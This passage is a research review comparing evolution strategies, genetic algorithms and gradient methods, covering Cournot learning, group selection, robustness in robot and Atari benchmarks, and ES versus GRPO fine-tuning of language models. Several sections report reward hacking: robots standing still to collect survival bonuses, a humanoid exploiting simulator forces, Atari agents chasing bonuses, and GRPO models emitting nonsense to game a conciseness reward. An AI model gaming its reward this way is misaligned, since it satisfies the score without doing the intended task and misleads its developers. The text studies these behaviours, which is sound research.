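*An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) tested the spite effect by running a genetic algorithm in two ways. In the social version, each firm had one output rule, and the algorithm copied and recombined rules across firms. In the individual version, each firm had a private population of rules, drew one for each market round, and recorded the profit. After 100 rounds, the algorithm bred a new set from that firm's own rules. The social version ended at the competitive output and the individual version at the Cournot output.

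In the two-firm market, if a firm tries its rules for 30 and 45 in different rounds against a rival that produces 30, it records profits of 900 and 675, so its private algorithm favors 30. The rival's profit drops to 450 when the firm plays 45, but this gives the rule for 45 no advantage, because the rival's rules don't compete with it for copies. Both versions use population selection, so copying the better-scoring variants can't be enough to make firms spiteful, and the result depends on whose payoffs the algorithm compares.

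Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, disputed this result for individual learning. Arifovic had found in 1994 that both social and individual learning led to the competitive output. In new simulations that varied the algorithm and the market, she and Maschek confirmed the result for social learning. They attributed the Cournot outcome under individual learning to the way Vriend scored the rules, combined with a specific cost function.

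Vallée and Yildizoglu replied that the scoring method matters. In Arifovic's method, a firm scores all its rules, including those it didn't play, by the profit they would have made at last period's price. In the two-firm market at a price of 40, the rule for 45 would score 30 × 45 = 1,350, although playing it would actually earn 675. The firm never learns that producing more lowers the price, so it expands until price equals cost. Its mistaken estimate of its own profit produces an outcome that looks like spite.

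If a firm can score a rule only by playing it, and plays it often enough, the score of a high-output rule reflects the drop in price that the extra output causes. Vallée and Yildizoglu simulated 20 firms with rising unit costs, for which the Cournot price was about 82 and the competitive price about 74. Firms that updated their rules after every round had trouble finding the Cournot price, but they reached it when they waited 50 or 100 rounds between updates and chose among their rules with some randomness. Firms that always played the rule with the best record tended to cut production too far.

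So Vriend's contrast still holds, but individual learners reach the Cournot output only if their experience shows them how they affect the price. In *Cournot or Walras*, Riechmann (2006) similarly attributes the difference between social and individual learning to how much information and sophistication the learners have. The same condition applies to a gradient learner, which can respond only to effects that show up in its own reward.

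### How far the competition for copies extends

Another experiment seems to contradict Vriend's social result. Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman (2004), in *The separation of economic versus EA parameters in EA-learning*, simulated four firms that drew their strategies from one shared pool. The Cournot output was 40 per firm and the competitive output was 50. With about 100 strategies in the pool, every run approached 40, even though the firms were learning socially. With four strategies, one per firm, results varied widely between runs, and some runs settled on outputs so high that the firms lost money. In one setup the average was near 50, but individual runs did not consistently end there.

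Alkemade and colleagues blame the scatter on a lack of diversity, which makes a tiny pool settle before it has found a good strategy. But the spite effect also predicts different outcomes for large and small pools. A strategy that raises output hurts the three strategies it plays against, while it competes for copies with all N − 1 others in the pool. Weighing its own loss against that average harm gives a stable output of

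200 / (5 − 3/(N − 1))

This is 50 for a pool of 4, 43.75 for a pool of 8 and about 40.2 for a pool of 100. In a large pool, most of a strategy's competitors are playing in other markets, so hurting its opponents gains it almost nothing.

The same reasoning may help explain the results of *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos, 2010), which gave each firm several strategies. The social versions of its algorithms bred all the firms' strategies together and often reached the Nash equilibrium, while the individual versions never did. Its test was also stricter than Vriend's because it checked each firm's strategies, and total output can match the equilibrium even when the separate strategies don't.

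The time over which selection compares agents also matters. In a single round against a rival committed to 45, an own-profit learner's best reply is 22.5, which earns it about 506 while the rival earns about 1,013. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) shows that imitators need not drive such learners out. In its model, firms choose between imitation and best response (the most profitable reply to the others' last outputs) by comparing the average profit each method has earned since its user adopted it.

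Suppose two imitators have produced 45 each for ten rounds, earning nothing, and one switches to best response by mistake. It earns 506 in the next round. The other earns 1,013, but its average over 11 rounds is 92, so best response looks better and that firm may switch too. Both firms then move to 30. Firms may also drift back to imitation, because the two methods earn the same when both firms produce 30. If mistakes in choosing a method are rarer than mistakes in choosing an output, the market can end up in the long run with all firms imitating at the competitive output or all best-responding at the Cournot output.

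Comparing firms across separate markets can even favor collusion. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many two-firm markets. A firm keeps its strategy if it earns at least its target profit, and otherwise switches to another, with some chance of picking any of them. In the long run the target must be at least the economy's average profit. In our example, two firms that each produce 22.5 earn 1,012.5 apiece, the most they can earn together. In a pair that competes harder, at least one firm earns less than this. As colluding pairs raise the average, that firm's profit falls below the average and the firm starts to experiment. If some pairs collude at some point, nearly all eventually do.

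Dixon suggests viewing this as group selection, with each pair of firms as a group. Collusion may fail to spread if unequal strategies give a pair a higher joint profit than any equal arrangement, or if dissatisfied firms always choose the exact best reply to their rival instead of experimenting at random.

### When selection favors cooperation

Group selection works against a disadvantage inside each group. Consider a cooperator, an individual that pays a cost to help everyone in its group, and a defector, which takes the help and pays nothing. Defectors do better than cooperators within any group, but groups with more cooperators do better than other groups. The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two effects. For groups of equal size, let p be a group's share of cooperators, W its average fitness and W̄ the average of W over all groups. The overall share p̄ then changes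 according to

W̄ · Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E[W · Δp]

The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The second term averages the change within each group, giving more weight to groups that grow faster.

Suppose two groups of 100 contain 80 and 20 cooperators. Each individual leaves 1 + 5p offspring, less 0.5 if it cooperates.

| Group | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Cooperators in next generation | Defectors in next generation | New share of cooperators |
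|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cooperators, 20 defectors | 4.5 | 5 | 360 | 100 | 78.3% |
| 20 cooperators, 80 defectors | 1.5 | 2 | 30 | 160 | 15.8% |
| Both together | – | – | 390 | 260 | 60% |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises from 50% to 60% overall, because the first group leaves 460 offspring and the second only 190. In the Price equation, the covariance is 0.405 and the within-group term is −0.08. Their sum, 0.325, divided by the average fitness of 3.25, gives the rise of 0.10.

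This requires groups that differ enough. If they had started with 60 and 40 cooperators, the overall share would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. The groups must also compete with each other. If each had to return to 100 members using only its own offspring, the first group's larger output would not increase its share of the population, and the overall share of cooperators would fall to 47%. The two imitating firms are in much the same position because each competes only with the other, so the harm they do to their shared market doesn't put either at a disadvantage.

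Dividing the population into groups once protects cooperation only temporarily. If the two groups keep growing separately under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 71% after four generations. By then almost everyone belongs to the first group, where defectors are still gaining, so the overall share starts to fall. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps creating groups with very different shares of cooperators.

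With these payoffs, random assignment creates enough variation only if groups have fewer than ten members. But in groups that small, cooperating raises the cooperator's own payoff, because its share of the benefit it creates (5/n in a group of n) is more than its cost of 0.5. Cooperation that lowers the cooperator's own payoff can spread only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, for example because copies of the same parent stay in one group. The claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish therefore depends on how those systems are grouped and which of them compete to be copied.

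A gradient learner rewarded for its own payoff would defect in a group of 100, since it gives up 0.5 by cooperating and gets back only 0.05. If the designer rewards it for the group's total payoff instead, cooperating adds 4.5 to its reward, and it learns to cooperate without any selection between groups.

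## Experiments with simulated robots and Atari games

Researchers first compared the trained agents themselves, not only their scores, on two standard benchmarks, robots in a physics simulator and Atari 2600 games. These tasks involve no other learning agent, so they are close to the fixed tasks in the theory, where ES with enough noise should produce networks that tolerate changes to their weights.

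### Changed weights

Lehman and colleagues tested this prediction in 2018 on a simulated humanoid that earns reward for walking fast without wasting energy. They trained the same network architecture, with about 167,000 weights, using ES, a GA and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. To prevent differences in skill from affecting the results, they compared ten agents from each method that scored about 6,000, which requires a competent walk.

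They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each agent, ran every copy for 100 episodes and divided the median copy's reward by the original's. With noise of σ = 0.02, the amount used in ES training, the ES agents kept significantly more of their reward than the others. The TRPO agents were significantly more robust than the GA agents, even when the GA agents' noise was reduced to the level used in their own training (σ = 0.00224).

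The TRPO result casts doubt on the idea that evolution in general makes networks robust. Of the three methods, the GA is the most like natural selection, while TRPO updates a single set of weights and never perturbs them at random. If copying the best individuals made networks robust, the GA agents should have been more robust than the TRPO agents. The ES agents' robustness more likely comes from the wide noise that ES averages over. The GA's mutations were only a ninth as large, because larger ones destabilized its training. The training budgets also differed, with ES using 1 million episodes and the GA 62.5 million.

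In the same year, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on seven algorithms and 13 games. They expected the agents from ES and the GA to tolerate weight noise best, but found no clear trend. If anything, the agents from two policy-gradient methods, A2C and IMPALA, were the most robust. This test was weaker than the humanoid one because it added noise only to the layers that process the image and compared agents with very different scores. An agent with a crude strategy could look robust because its score had little room to fall. Still, the test provides no evidence that the humanoid result extends to Atari.

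In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (October 2026), the nearest thing to a replication, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues compared ES and a GA with PPO, a widely used relative of TRPO, and with population-based training (PBT) of eight PPO learners. They scaled the noise to the size of each layer's weights, since the same noise does more damage to small weights than to large ones, and measured how much noise it took for half the copies to fail the task. Across 13 settings, from balancing a pole to navigating rooms, the median ES agent tolerated 3.9 times as much noise as PPO. ES stayed ahead under every other definition of noise tolerance they tried, including Lehman and colleagues' own score, though its lead over PPO ranged from 2.2 to 5.7 times.

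Because random weight noise resembles ES's own training, Nisioti and colleagues repeated the test by changing the weights in the direction of PPO's updates, and found PPO just as fragile as under random noise.

The GA did better here than on the humanoid. It tolerated 2.3 times as much noise as PPO, although the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that its mutations were five times as large as ES's noise in most of these tasks, whereas on the humanoid they were a ninth as large. Another is that Nisioti and colleagues tested the average of the GA's population instead of its best member, and an average may lie further from the edge of a region of good parameters. PBT tolerated twice as much noise as PPO, but copying strong members may not be the cause. Its eight learners shared one training budget, so each made only an eighth as many updates as the single PPO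 learner, which could also explain the difference.

### Changed tasks

Nisioti and colleagues also tested whether tolerance of weight noise is useful. They changed the task 19 times during training without signaling the change, for example by reversing the controls. They scored each method on how well it learned each task minus how much it later forgot. ES was significantly better than every gradient method in eight of 18 settings, and no gradient method had a comparable lead in any. Methods also tended to score better when more of their noisy copies could solve both the current task and the next one. If networks that solve both tasks lie close to the current one, an agent can learn the new task without forgetting the old one.

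Although the GA and ES are both evolutionary methods, they produced nearly opposite dispositions. The GA learned new tasks best in ten of the 18 settings but forgot more than ES in all of them. When the controls were reversed in Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill), ES agents kept to the first arrangement they had learned, while the GA relearned the controls after every switch. Nisioti and colleagues attribute the GA's relearning to the spread of its population, since a member far from the others may already solve the new task and can then take over.

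On HalfCheetah, a running robot, however, the gradient methods scored higher than ES whether or not the task changed. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good solutions there need precisely set weights, which ES smooths over. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, an earlier comparison by Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), also found that evolutionary methods often beat gradient methods at carrying skills to harder tasks, though results varied between the evolutionary methods.

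Further gradient training doesn't seem to preserve whatever stability ES offers. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (Martínez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that ES gave more consistent results than PPO across repeated runs on three simulated robots, though it was up to 20 times slower. PPO was just as sensitive to its settings when it started from networks trained with ES. PPO also failed to learn two of the three robot tasks, so poor settings may explain part of the difference in consistency.

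### Changed observations, starting positions and opponents

Lehman and colleagues left open whether tolerance of changed weights extends to other kinds of change. For changed actions, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof by Lee and Yoon that a policy on a flat peak in weight space also tolerates some change in its actions. Changing the weights changes the actions, so a policy that keeps its reward under small weight changes also keeps it under the action changes they produce. The guarantee covers only those action changes, so a network whose actions barely respond to its weights could easily pass a weight-noise test and still have almost no guarantee about its actions.

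Early evidence on how well agents handle changed starting conditions was discouraging. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with two versions of evolution strategies. They then played each finished agent 30 times, waiting a random number of frames at the start of each game. The same network often got very different scores. The best Breakout agent averaged about 106 points with a standard deviation of 158. One Qbert agent had found a bug worth nearly a million points but scored low in 22 of its 30 games. Training with noisy weights therefore doesn't guarantee an agent that can handle a slightly different start. Gradient training may do no better, since the study didn't put gradient-trained agents through the same test.

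When Such and colleagues added noise to the screen image, agents whose policies were trained directly, whether by population methods (ES and the GA) or gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), lost a smaller share of their scores than agents from value-based methods, which learn to predict the reward each action will bring. However, the value-based agents had higher scores to begin with, and Such and colleagues had not yet controlled for that.

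*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested PPO agents with noise in their observations and actions. It concluded that robustness to one tested change does not ensure robustness to another, even when both affect the same component, such as the observations. None of these experiments varied a trained opponent, so robustness to different opponents would need a separate test.

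### Random actions and simple strategies

ES randomizes weights instead of actions, so its agents can act almost without randomness. PPO randomizes actions heavily at first, so its agents have to learn strategies that work despite frequent unintended actions. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) argues that this leads agents trained with the two methods to behave differently.

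In the shooting game Centipede and in Breakout, their ES agents moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game, while PPO agents moved around. An agent whose actions keep getting disturbed cannot hold an exact position. The ES agents' simple strategy beat PPO's in Centipede but lost in Breakout, where they never progressed beyond it.

Milano and Nolfi then added random noise to the actions of ES agents while training them on three walking robots. Very small noise (a standard deviation of 0.01) improved results on two robots and did not worsen them on the third. Noise as large as PPO's made results significantly worse on all three. This experiment tests whether ES can learn under action noise, not whether a trained ES agent can withstand it.

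ES also had more trouble with luck in the environment. In Slime Volley, a simple volleyball game against a fixed opponent, PPO soon learned to play well and ES failed. Early scores depend heavily on where the ball is launched. If a change to the weights adds one point but a lucky launch adds three, a worse copy with a lucky launch outscores the better copy by two points, and ES moves the weights the wrong way. PPO subtracts a baseline, which removes much of this luck. ES did learn the game when every second launch mirrored the one before, and it improved further when both copies in each mirrored pair got the same launches. This weakness therefore comes from how ES scores its copies and can be partly fixed.

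A gradient learner that explores with random actions can still settle on a poor, simple strategy. In the submarine game Seaquest, the ES agents of Chrabaszcz et al. dived to the sea floor, shot left and right, and soon died for lack of oxygen. Such et al. found that A2C, ES and GA agents all settled on this same strategy. They also trained an image classifier to identify from a single frame which algorithm was playing. It was usually right, but in Seaquest it most often confused these three algorithms with each other. In this game, at least, the gradient-trained A2C agents behaved more like the evolved agents than like agents trained with value-based methods.

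*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used gradient training without selection to train eight PPO policies at once, pushing them to behave differently from one another. Every independently trained PPO policy got stuck patrolling near the sea floor. In four of five runs, the best policy in the diverse group worked just below the surface and outscored all the independently trained policies. The population helped here because its members differed.

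### Rewards that suit one method and mislead the other

The clearest difference in behavior came from a survival bonus. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2020), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, trained five simulated robots with ES and PPO on rewards that other researchers had designed for reinforcement learning. The robots earned reward for moving towards a target and a bonus for every step they stayed upright, and lost reward for using electricity and straining their joints. On four of the five robots, ES earned more reward than PPO, yet the PPO robots were much better at walking to the target. In most runs, the ES robots found a posture in which they could stand still. Standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earned these robots about 1,000 points in bonuses, with almost no penalties. The ES humanoid, which couldn't balance indefinitely,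 moved on the spot to delay its fall.

This is reward hacking, and it also shows that matching two agents on reward doesn't guarantee that they do the same thing.

Pagliuca and colleagues then designed rewards for ES. Rewarding only speed towards the target was enough for two of the robots, and two others needed small additions. Under the speed reward, the humanoid learned a new exploit. It forced its joints past their limits and then reversed its motors, and the simulator's correcting force launched it forward before it fell. It walked properly in most runs after the reward gained a penalty for forcing the joints, a bonus of 0.75 per step for staying upright and a penalty for facing the wrong way. PPO did much worse with the new rewards than before on every robot except the humanoid, whose reward still included a large bonus.

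They again attribute this to the randomness of PPO's actions. A robot that keeps getting disturbed has to learn not to fall before it can learn to walk, so the bonus helps it. It also cannot easily stand still in a fragile pose. A robot with steady actions can learn to walk directly, so the bonus only distracts it.

Later results show this can't be the whole explanation. In 2022 Milano and Nolfi repeated the comparison with two more gradient methods, TD3 and SAC. TD3 trains a deterministic policy, like ES, but without the bonus one robot failed to learn to walk with it, and another failed in some runs. SAC trains a deliberately random policy, like PPO, but robots trained with it learned to walk without the bonus in most runs. A third robot learned to walk without the bonus under all four methods, and covered less distance with the bonus. The gradient methods differed from each other about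 as much as PPO differed from ES, so standing still to collect a bonus is not a sign of selection as such.

Some strange ES behavior on Atari may have a similar origin. A Qbert agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept jumping to its death to lure an enemy after it, because killing the enemy earned enough points for a new life. Their agents for Alien and Space Invaders also pursued large bonuses, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. Developers of gradient methods often cap the reward for any single event, which reduces the incentive to pursue such bonuses. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not cap rewards, and they attribute the bonus-chasing in Alien and Space Invaders to that choice.

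## Experiments with language models fine-tuned both ways

Since September 2025, several groups have fine-tuned the same language models with evolution strategies (ES) and with GRPO and compared the results. These models are far larger than the networks in the robot and Atari experiments, and they start with abilities that the new training should not change, such as recalling facts and following instructions. Researchers can therefore check how each method affects behavior that the reward does not measure, which is where theory predicts that ES will drift.

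### Accuracy on the trained task

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used ES to train all the weights of seven Qwen and Llama models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, the first time this had worked on models so large. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For every model, ES used 30 noisy copies per round, 200 training puzzles and 500 rounds. They gave the gradient methods the same total number of scored answers. ES did best on all seven models, and it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 10.0% to 60.5%.

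The size of ES's lead over GRPO depends on the version of GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B reached 32.5% with an implementation that Qiu and colleagues tuned for each model, 37.8% with a second implementation that used standard settings, and 43.8% with a variant called Dr. GRPO. ES leads the first by 28 points and Dr. GRPO by about 17.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found the opposite ranking. They compared ES and GRPO on two small models and four math and reasoning tasks, again with 200 training examples each. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The gap was much larger for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Qiu and colleagues' ES result for the same model and puzzle was similar, at 16.8%, but their best gradient method reached only 14.9%. The ranking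 flipped for this model because GRPO did much better in Abdi and colleagues' study. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, both methods scored higher in Abdi and colleagues' study than in Qiu and colleagues', but the difference was larger for GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on four tasks, tuning ES over three settings and GRPO over four. After 100 rounds, ES led on three tasks and trailed by 6.8 points on the fourth, chemistry questions. After 300 rounds, it led on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Scores this close make it easier to compare the models' dispositions.

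### A small test of reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to give shorter answers. The reward depended on how concise an answer was, not on whether it was right, so a model could earn it by writing something short and useless. GRPO runs with no KL penalty, or a weak one (weight 0.01), sometimes produced nonsense symbols instead of words. Stronger penalties prevented this. None of the ES runs produced nonsense, although they had no KL penalty and earned about as much reward.

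The reward from ES also varied less between runs. Across four random seeds, its standard deviation was 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for the GRPO settings that scored well. With the smaller of two noise levels, ES also kept the model's outputs closer to those of the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.27, compared with averages of 0.86 to 1.59 for the GRPO settings. With more noise, ES earned more reward, but its KL divergence rose to 0.81. The GRPO averages exclude runs that hacked the reward.

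Qiu and colleagues explain the difference partly by how each method explores. GRPO samples every token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's probabilities, so it may at some point sample a token that leads to cheating and then reinforce it. In their version of ES, each noisy copy of the model gives only its most likely answer. They also argue that a cheating solution rarely has other high-scoring solutions near it, so it scores poorly when ES averages reward over nearby weights.

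That second argument applies only to fragile tricks. The ES-trained robots that stood still to collect a survival bonus had evidently found a trick that withstood the noise, so ES isn't immune to reward hacking, even if it avoids some kinds.

The experiment was very small, with one model, two training prompts, four runs per setting and one way to cheat. ES earned about as much reward as GRPO while giving sensible answers, so cheating offered little extra reward. A more demanding test would use a task on which cheating earns much more reward than honest work. In their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Qiu and colleagues still listed a lower tendency to reward hacking among the advantages of ES, but answer length was still the only behavioral test they showed.

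### Effects on abilities outside the training task

Abdi and colleagues gave the first warning about side effects. While training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and GRPO, they tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. ES came close to its best Countdown score by round 200, but with further training the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

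Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their four tasks in sequence, giving ES 100 rounds on each. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, depending on the stage. They then tested abilities that neither method had trained. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the ES model fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the ES model rose from 79.7% to 81.9%, while the GRPO model fell to 78.4%. The GRPO model had reached 81.7% before the last stage, which trained it to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

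Hoy and colleagues turned off the KL penalty in GRPO, so it can't explain why GRPO moved the model less in their experiment. The most likely cause is the gradient updates themselves.

They also measured changes in the models' outputs. For each stage, they divided the average KL divergence on the three other tasks by the divergence on the task being trained. Averaged over three runs, this ratio was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, so relative to the trained task, ES changed outputs on the other tasks more than GRPO did. But on Countdown, ES changed the outputs less than GRPO did in the first stage (0.21 against 0.38). This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that ES can stay closer to the original model on the trained task. Someone who measured only that task would conclude that ES changes the model less.

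Drift varied greatly between ES runs. The ratio of 0.53 had a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.11 for GRPO. ES runs had very similar accuracy on a task just after training on it, but by the end of the sequence their Countdown scores had a standard deviation of almost nine points. This fits the random-walk theory. GRPO looked less consistent on the trained tasks, but some of that variation came from measurement, because its recorded math scores for the untrained base model already had a standard deviation of four points.

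Under ES, the same sequence did more damage to a second model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% after the first stage to 20.3% after the last, while under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. However, Hoy and colleagues trained this model only once with each method.

Distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Hoy and colleagues moved the weights increasingly far along the direction of each method's update and, for comparison, along random directions. Moving along the ES direction harmed abilities outside the training task about as much as moving in a random direction did, while moving the same distance along the GRPO direction harmed them more.

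Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found similar evidence by undoing parts of the training. In their four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. They then reset weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed least. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable and dropped noticeably only once they had reset a large share of the weights. Most of the individual weight changes ES makes therefore contribute little to accuracy on the task.

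### Why ES forgets in some experiments and not in others

Abdi and colleagues blamed the forgetting on the size of the weight changes, but Ba and colleagues saw large weight changes without broad forgetting. They concluded that earlier studies had overfitted to small training sets. Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples, while Ba and colleagues made two passes over the GSM8K school math word problems.

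Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) test this explanation more directly in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 200 Countdown examples with different numbers of noisy copies and ran each setting three times. The table gives the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Noisy copies per round | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
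|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

If the small training set were the main cause, adding copies should not have helped, because the examples stayed the same. The theory of drift predicts the improvement, since using 256 copies instead of 30 divides expected squared drift by about 8.5. Hoy and colleagues also found evidence against overfitting as a full explanation. They used 200 examples per task and saw no sign of overfitting on held-out questions from the trained tasks, yet MMLU scores still declined.

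Ba and colleagues changed both the task and the amount of data, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Schweighofer and colleagues found that training on GSM8K caused no pronounced forgetting on average, even with 200 examples and 30 copies, while training on Countdown caused more. So Ba and colleagues might have seen little forgetting with a small GSM8K training set too.

Schweighofer and colleagues also question whether "forgetting" is the right word. In one Countdown run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds but returned to its original level by the end. Permanently lost knowledge wouldn't recover without new training on it, but a random walk can carry a model into a region where it does worse and out again. The drift can still cause harm if a developer stops training while accuracy is low and deploys that model.

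The recovery helps explain why studies can disagree when they test one run, at one stopping point, on one other benchmark. With 30 copies, the average HellaSwag change over three runs was −8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Abdi and colleagues tracked only this benchmark. Run length also matters, since ES's accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply when Hoy and colleagues gave it 300 rounds per task instead of 100.

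GRPO can also damage other abilities. After Schweighofer and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on ProofWriter, a logical reasoning task, it lost considerable accuracy on other tasks, mostly on GSM8K, even though the training used a KL penalty. Across their models and tasks, the median change in untrained abilities was −2.5 points for ES with 30 copies and +0.3 for GRPO, but both methods produced large gains and large losses in some settings.

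A population large enough to learn the trained task may still be too small to protect a model's other abilities, so developers who choose its size by looking only at that task may miss the problem. Ba and colleagues found that 16 copies earned almost the same training reward as 64 on models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The number needed for learning also depends on the reward. Cho and Han report in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that one copy can be enough when the reward is based on cross-entropy, which reflects the probability the model gives to the right answer. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, training often needs about 30 copies, because different copies can get the same score, leaving no difference to base the update on.

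Developers can also limit drift without a larger population. Schweighofer and colleagues used anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights towards their starting values at every ES update. This kept performance on other tasks stable without reducing accuracy on the trained one, and it took far less compute than a large population. It limits changes to the weights roughly as a KL penalty limits changes to the outputs. Much of the forgetting in these experiments therefore comes from a particular ES setup, which developers can change while still using selection.

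### How varied the models' answers are

The two methods also affect how many different answers a model gives when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Researchers measure this with Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K independently sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its expected Pass@K on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

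A model can improve on Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, and get worse on Pass@K, the share of problems it solves at least once in K tries. Suppose model A always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, while model B solves each 40% of the time. Model A has the higher Pass@1, 50% against 40%, but with 32 tries it still solves only one problem, while model B almost certainly solves both.

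Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal computation, with 32 noisy copies for ES and eight answers per prompt for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on that task and five others. They trained a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on harder math problems and tested it on four math benchmarks. The averages, in percent, were:

| Model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: base | GRPO | ES |
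|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO had the best Pass@1 on every model, and ES had the best Pass@32. GRPO scored below the untrained model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task in the GSM8K experiment. Ba and colleagues also tracked entropy while training Qwen2.5-1.5B. Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all the probability on one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, entropy fell substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES.

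Whether ES preserved untrained abilities in this experiment depends on the measure. On the five tasks other than GSM8K, each model's average Pass@32 rose under ES and fell under GRPO. But when each question was asked only once, GRPO did slightly better for every model. Average Pass@1 rose by 0.7 to 2.3 points under GRPO and changed by −0.5 to +1.5 points under ES.

In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 32 billion weights. Like several of Qiu's team, they are from Cognizant AI Lab. They trained six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K, using both methods. Gradient training usually gave better accuracy on a single try, but ES typically matched it at two tries and did better with more. For the largest models, they compared their ES versions with models that other groups had trained by gradient methods and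 released. ES again did better with repeated sampling, but differences in those groups' training recipes could explain part of that lead.

Ba and colleagues attribute the variety to the ES population. If two noisy copies solve a problem with probabilities of 90% and 10%, taking one answer from each gives at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. Taking two answers from a single model with a 50% success rate does so only 75% of the time. By this measure, a varied population always does at least as well as a uniform one with the same average success rate.

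But users get only the network at the center, not the noisy copies. Ba and colleagues prove that the center's Pass@K improves under certain conditions, one of which is that its success rates closely match those of the population after weighting by reward. The match required depends on K and on how much the weighted population improves on the old center. For 32 tries and an improvement of five percentage points, the average KL divergence between the two sets of success rates must be below about 0.000005. ES may still improve Pass@32 when this condition fails, but the proof wouldn't account for that improvement.

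A simpler explanation is that the two methods collect answers for scoring differently. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of samples and various wrong ones in the rest. GRPO scores sampled answers, so it can still increase the expected reward by making the right answer more likely. In the ES software that Qiu and colleagues wrote, and that Hayes and colleagues also used, each noisy copy of the model gives only its most likely answer. If that answer is right, the copy already gets full reward, and making the answer more likely doesn't increase it. Some of the difference in diversity may therefore come from scoring one fixed answer per copy. An ES run that scored randomly sampled answers would help separate this from the effect of noise in the weights.

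ES might also preserve variety only because the model learns less. In Ba and colleagues' experiment, ES improved GSM8K accuracy less than GRPO did on the two smaller models, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 91.8% to 91.0%. Hayes and colleagues address this objection by counting the problems that a model gained or lost through training. On three math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 84 problems under ES and lost 24. A released version of the same model trained with a gradient method gained 52 and lost 106. Fewer losses alone could mean that ES had changed the model little, but the additional gains show that the model learned.

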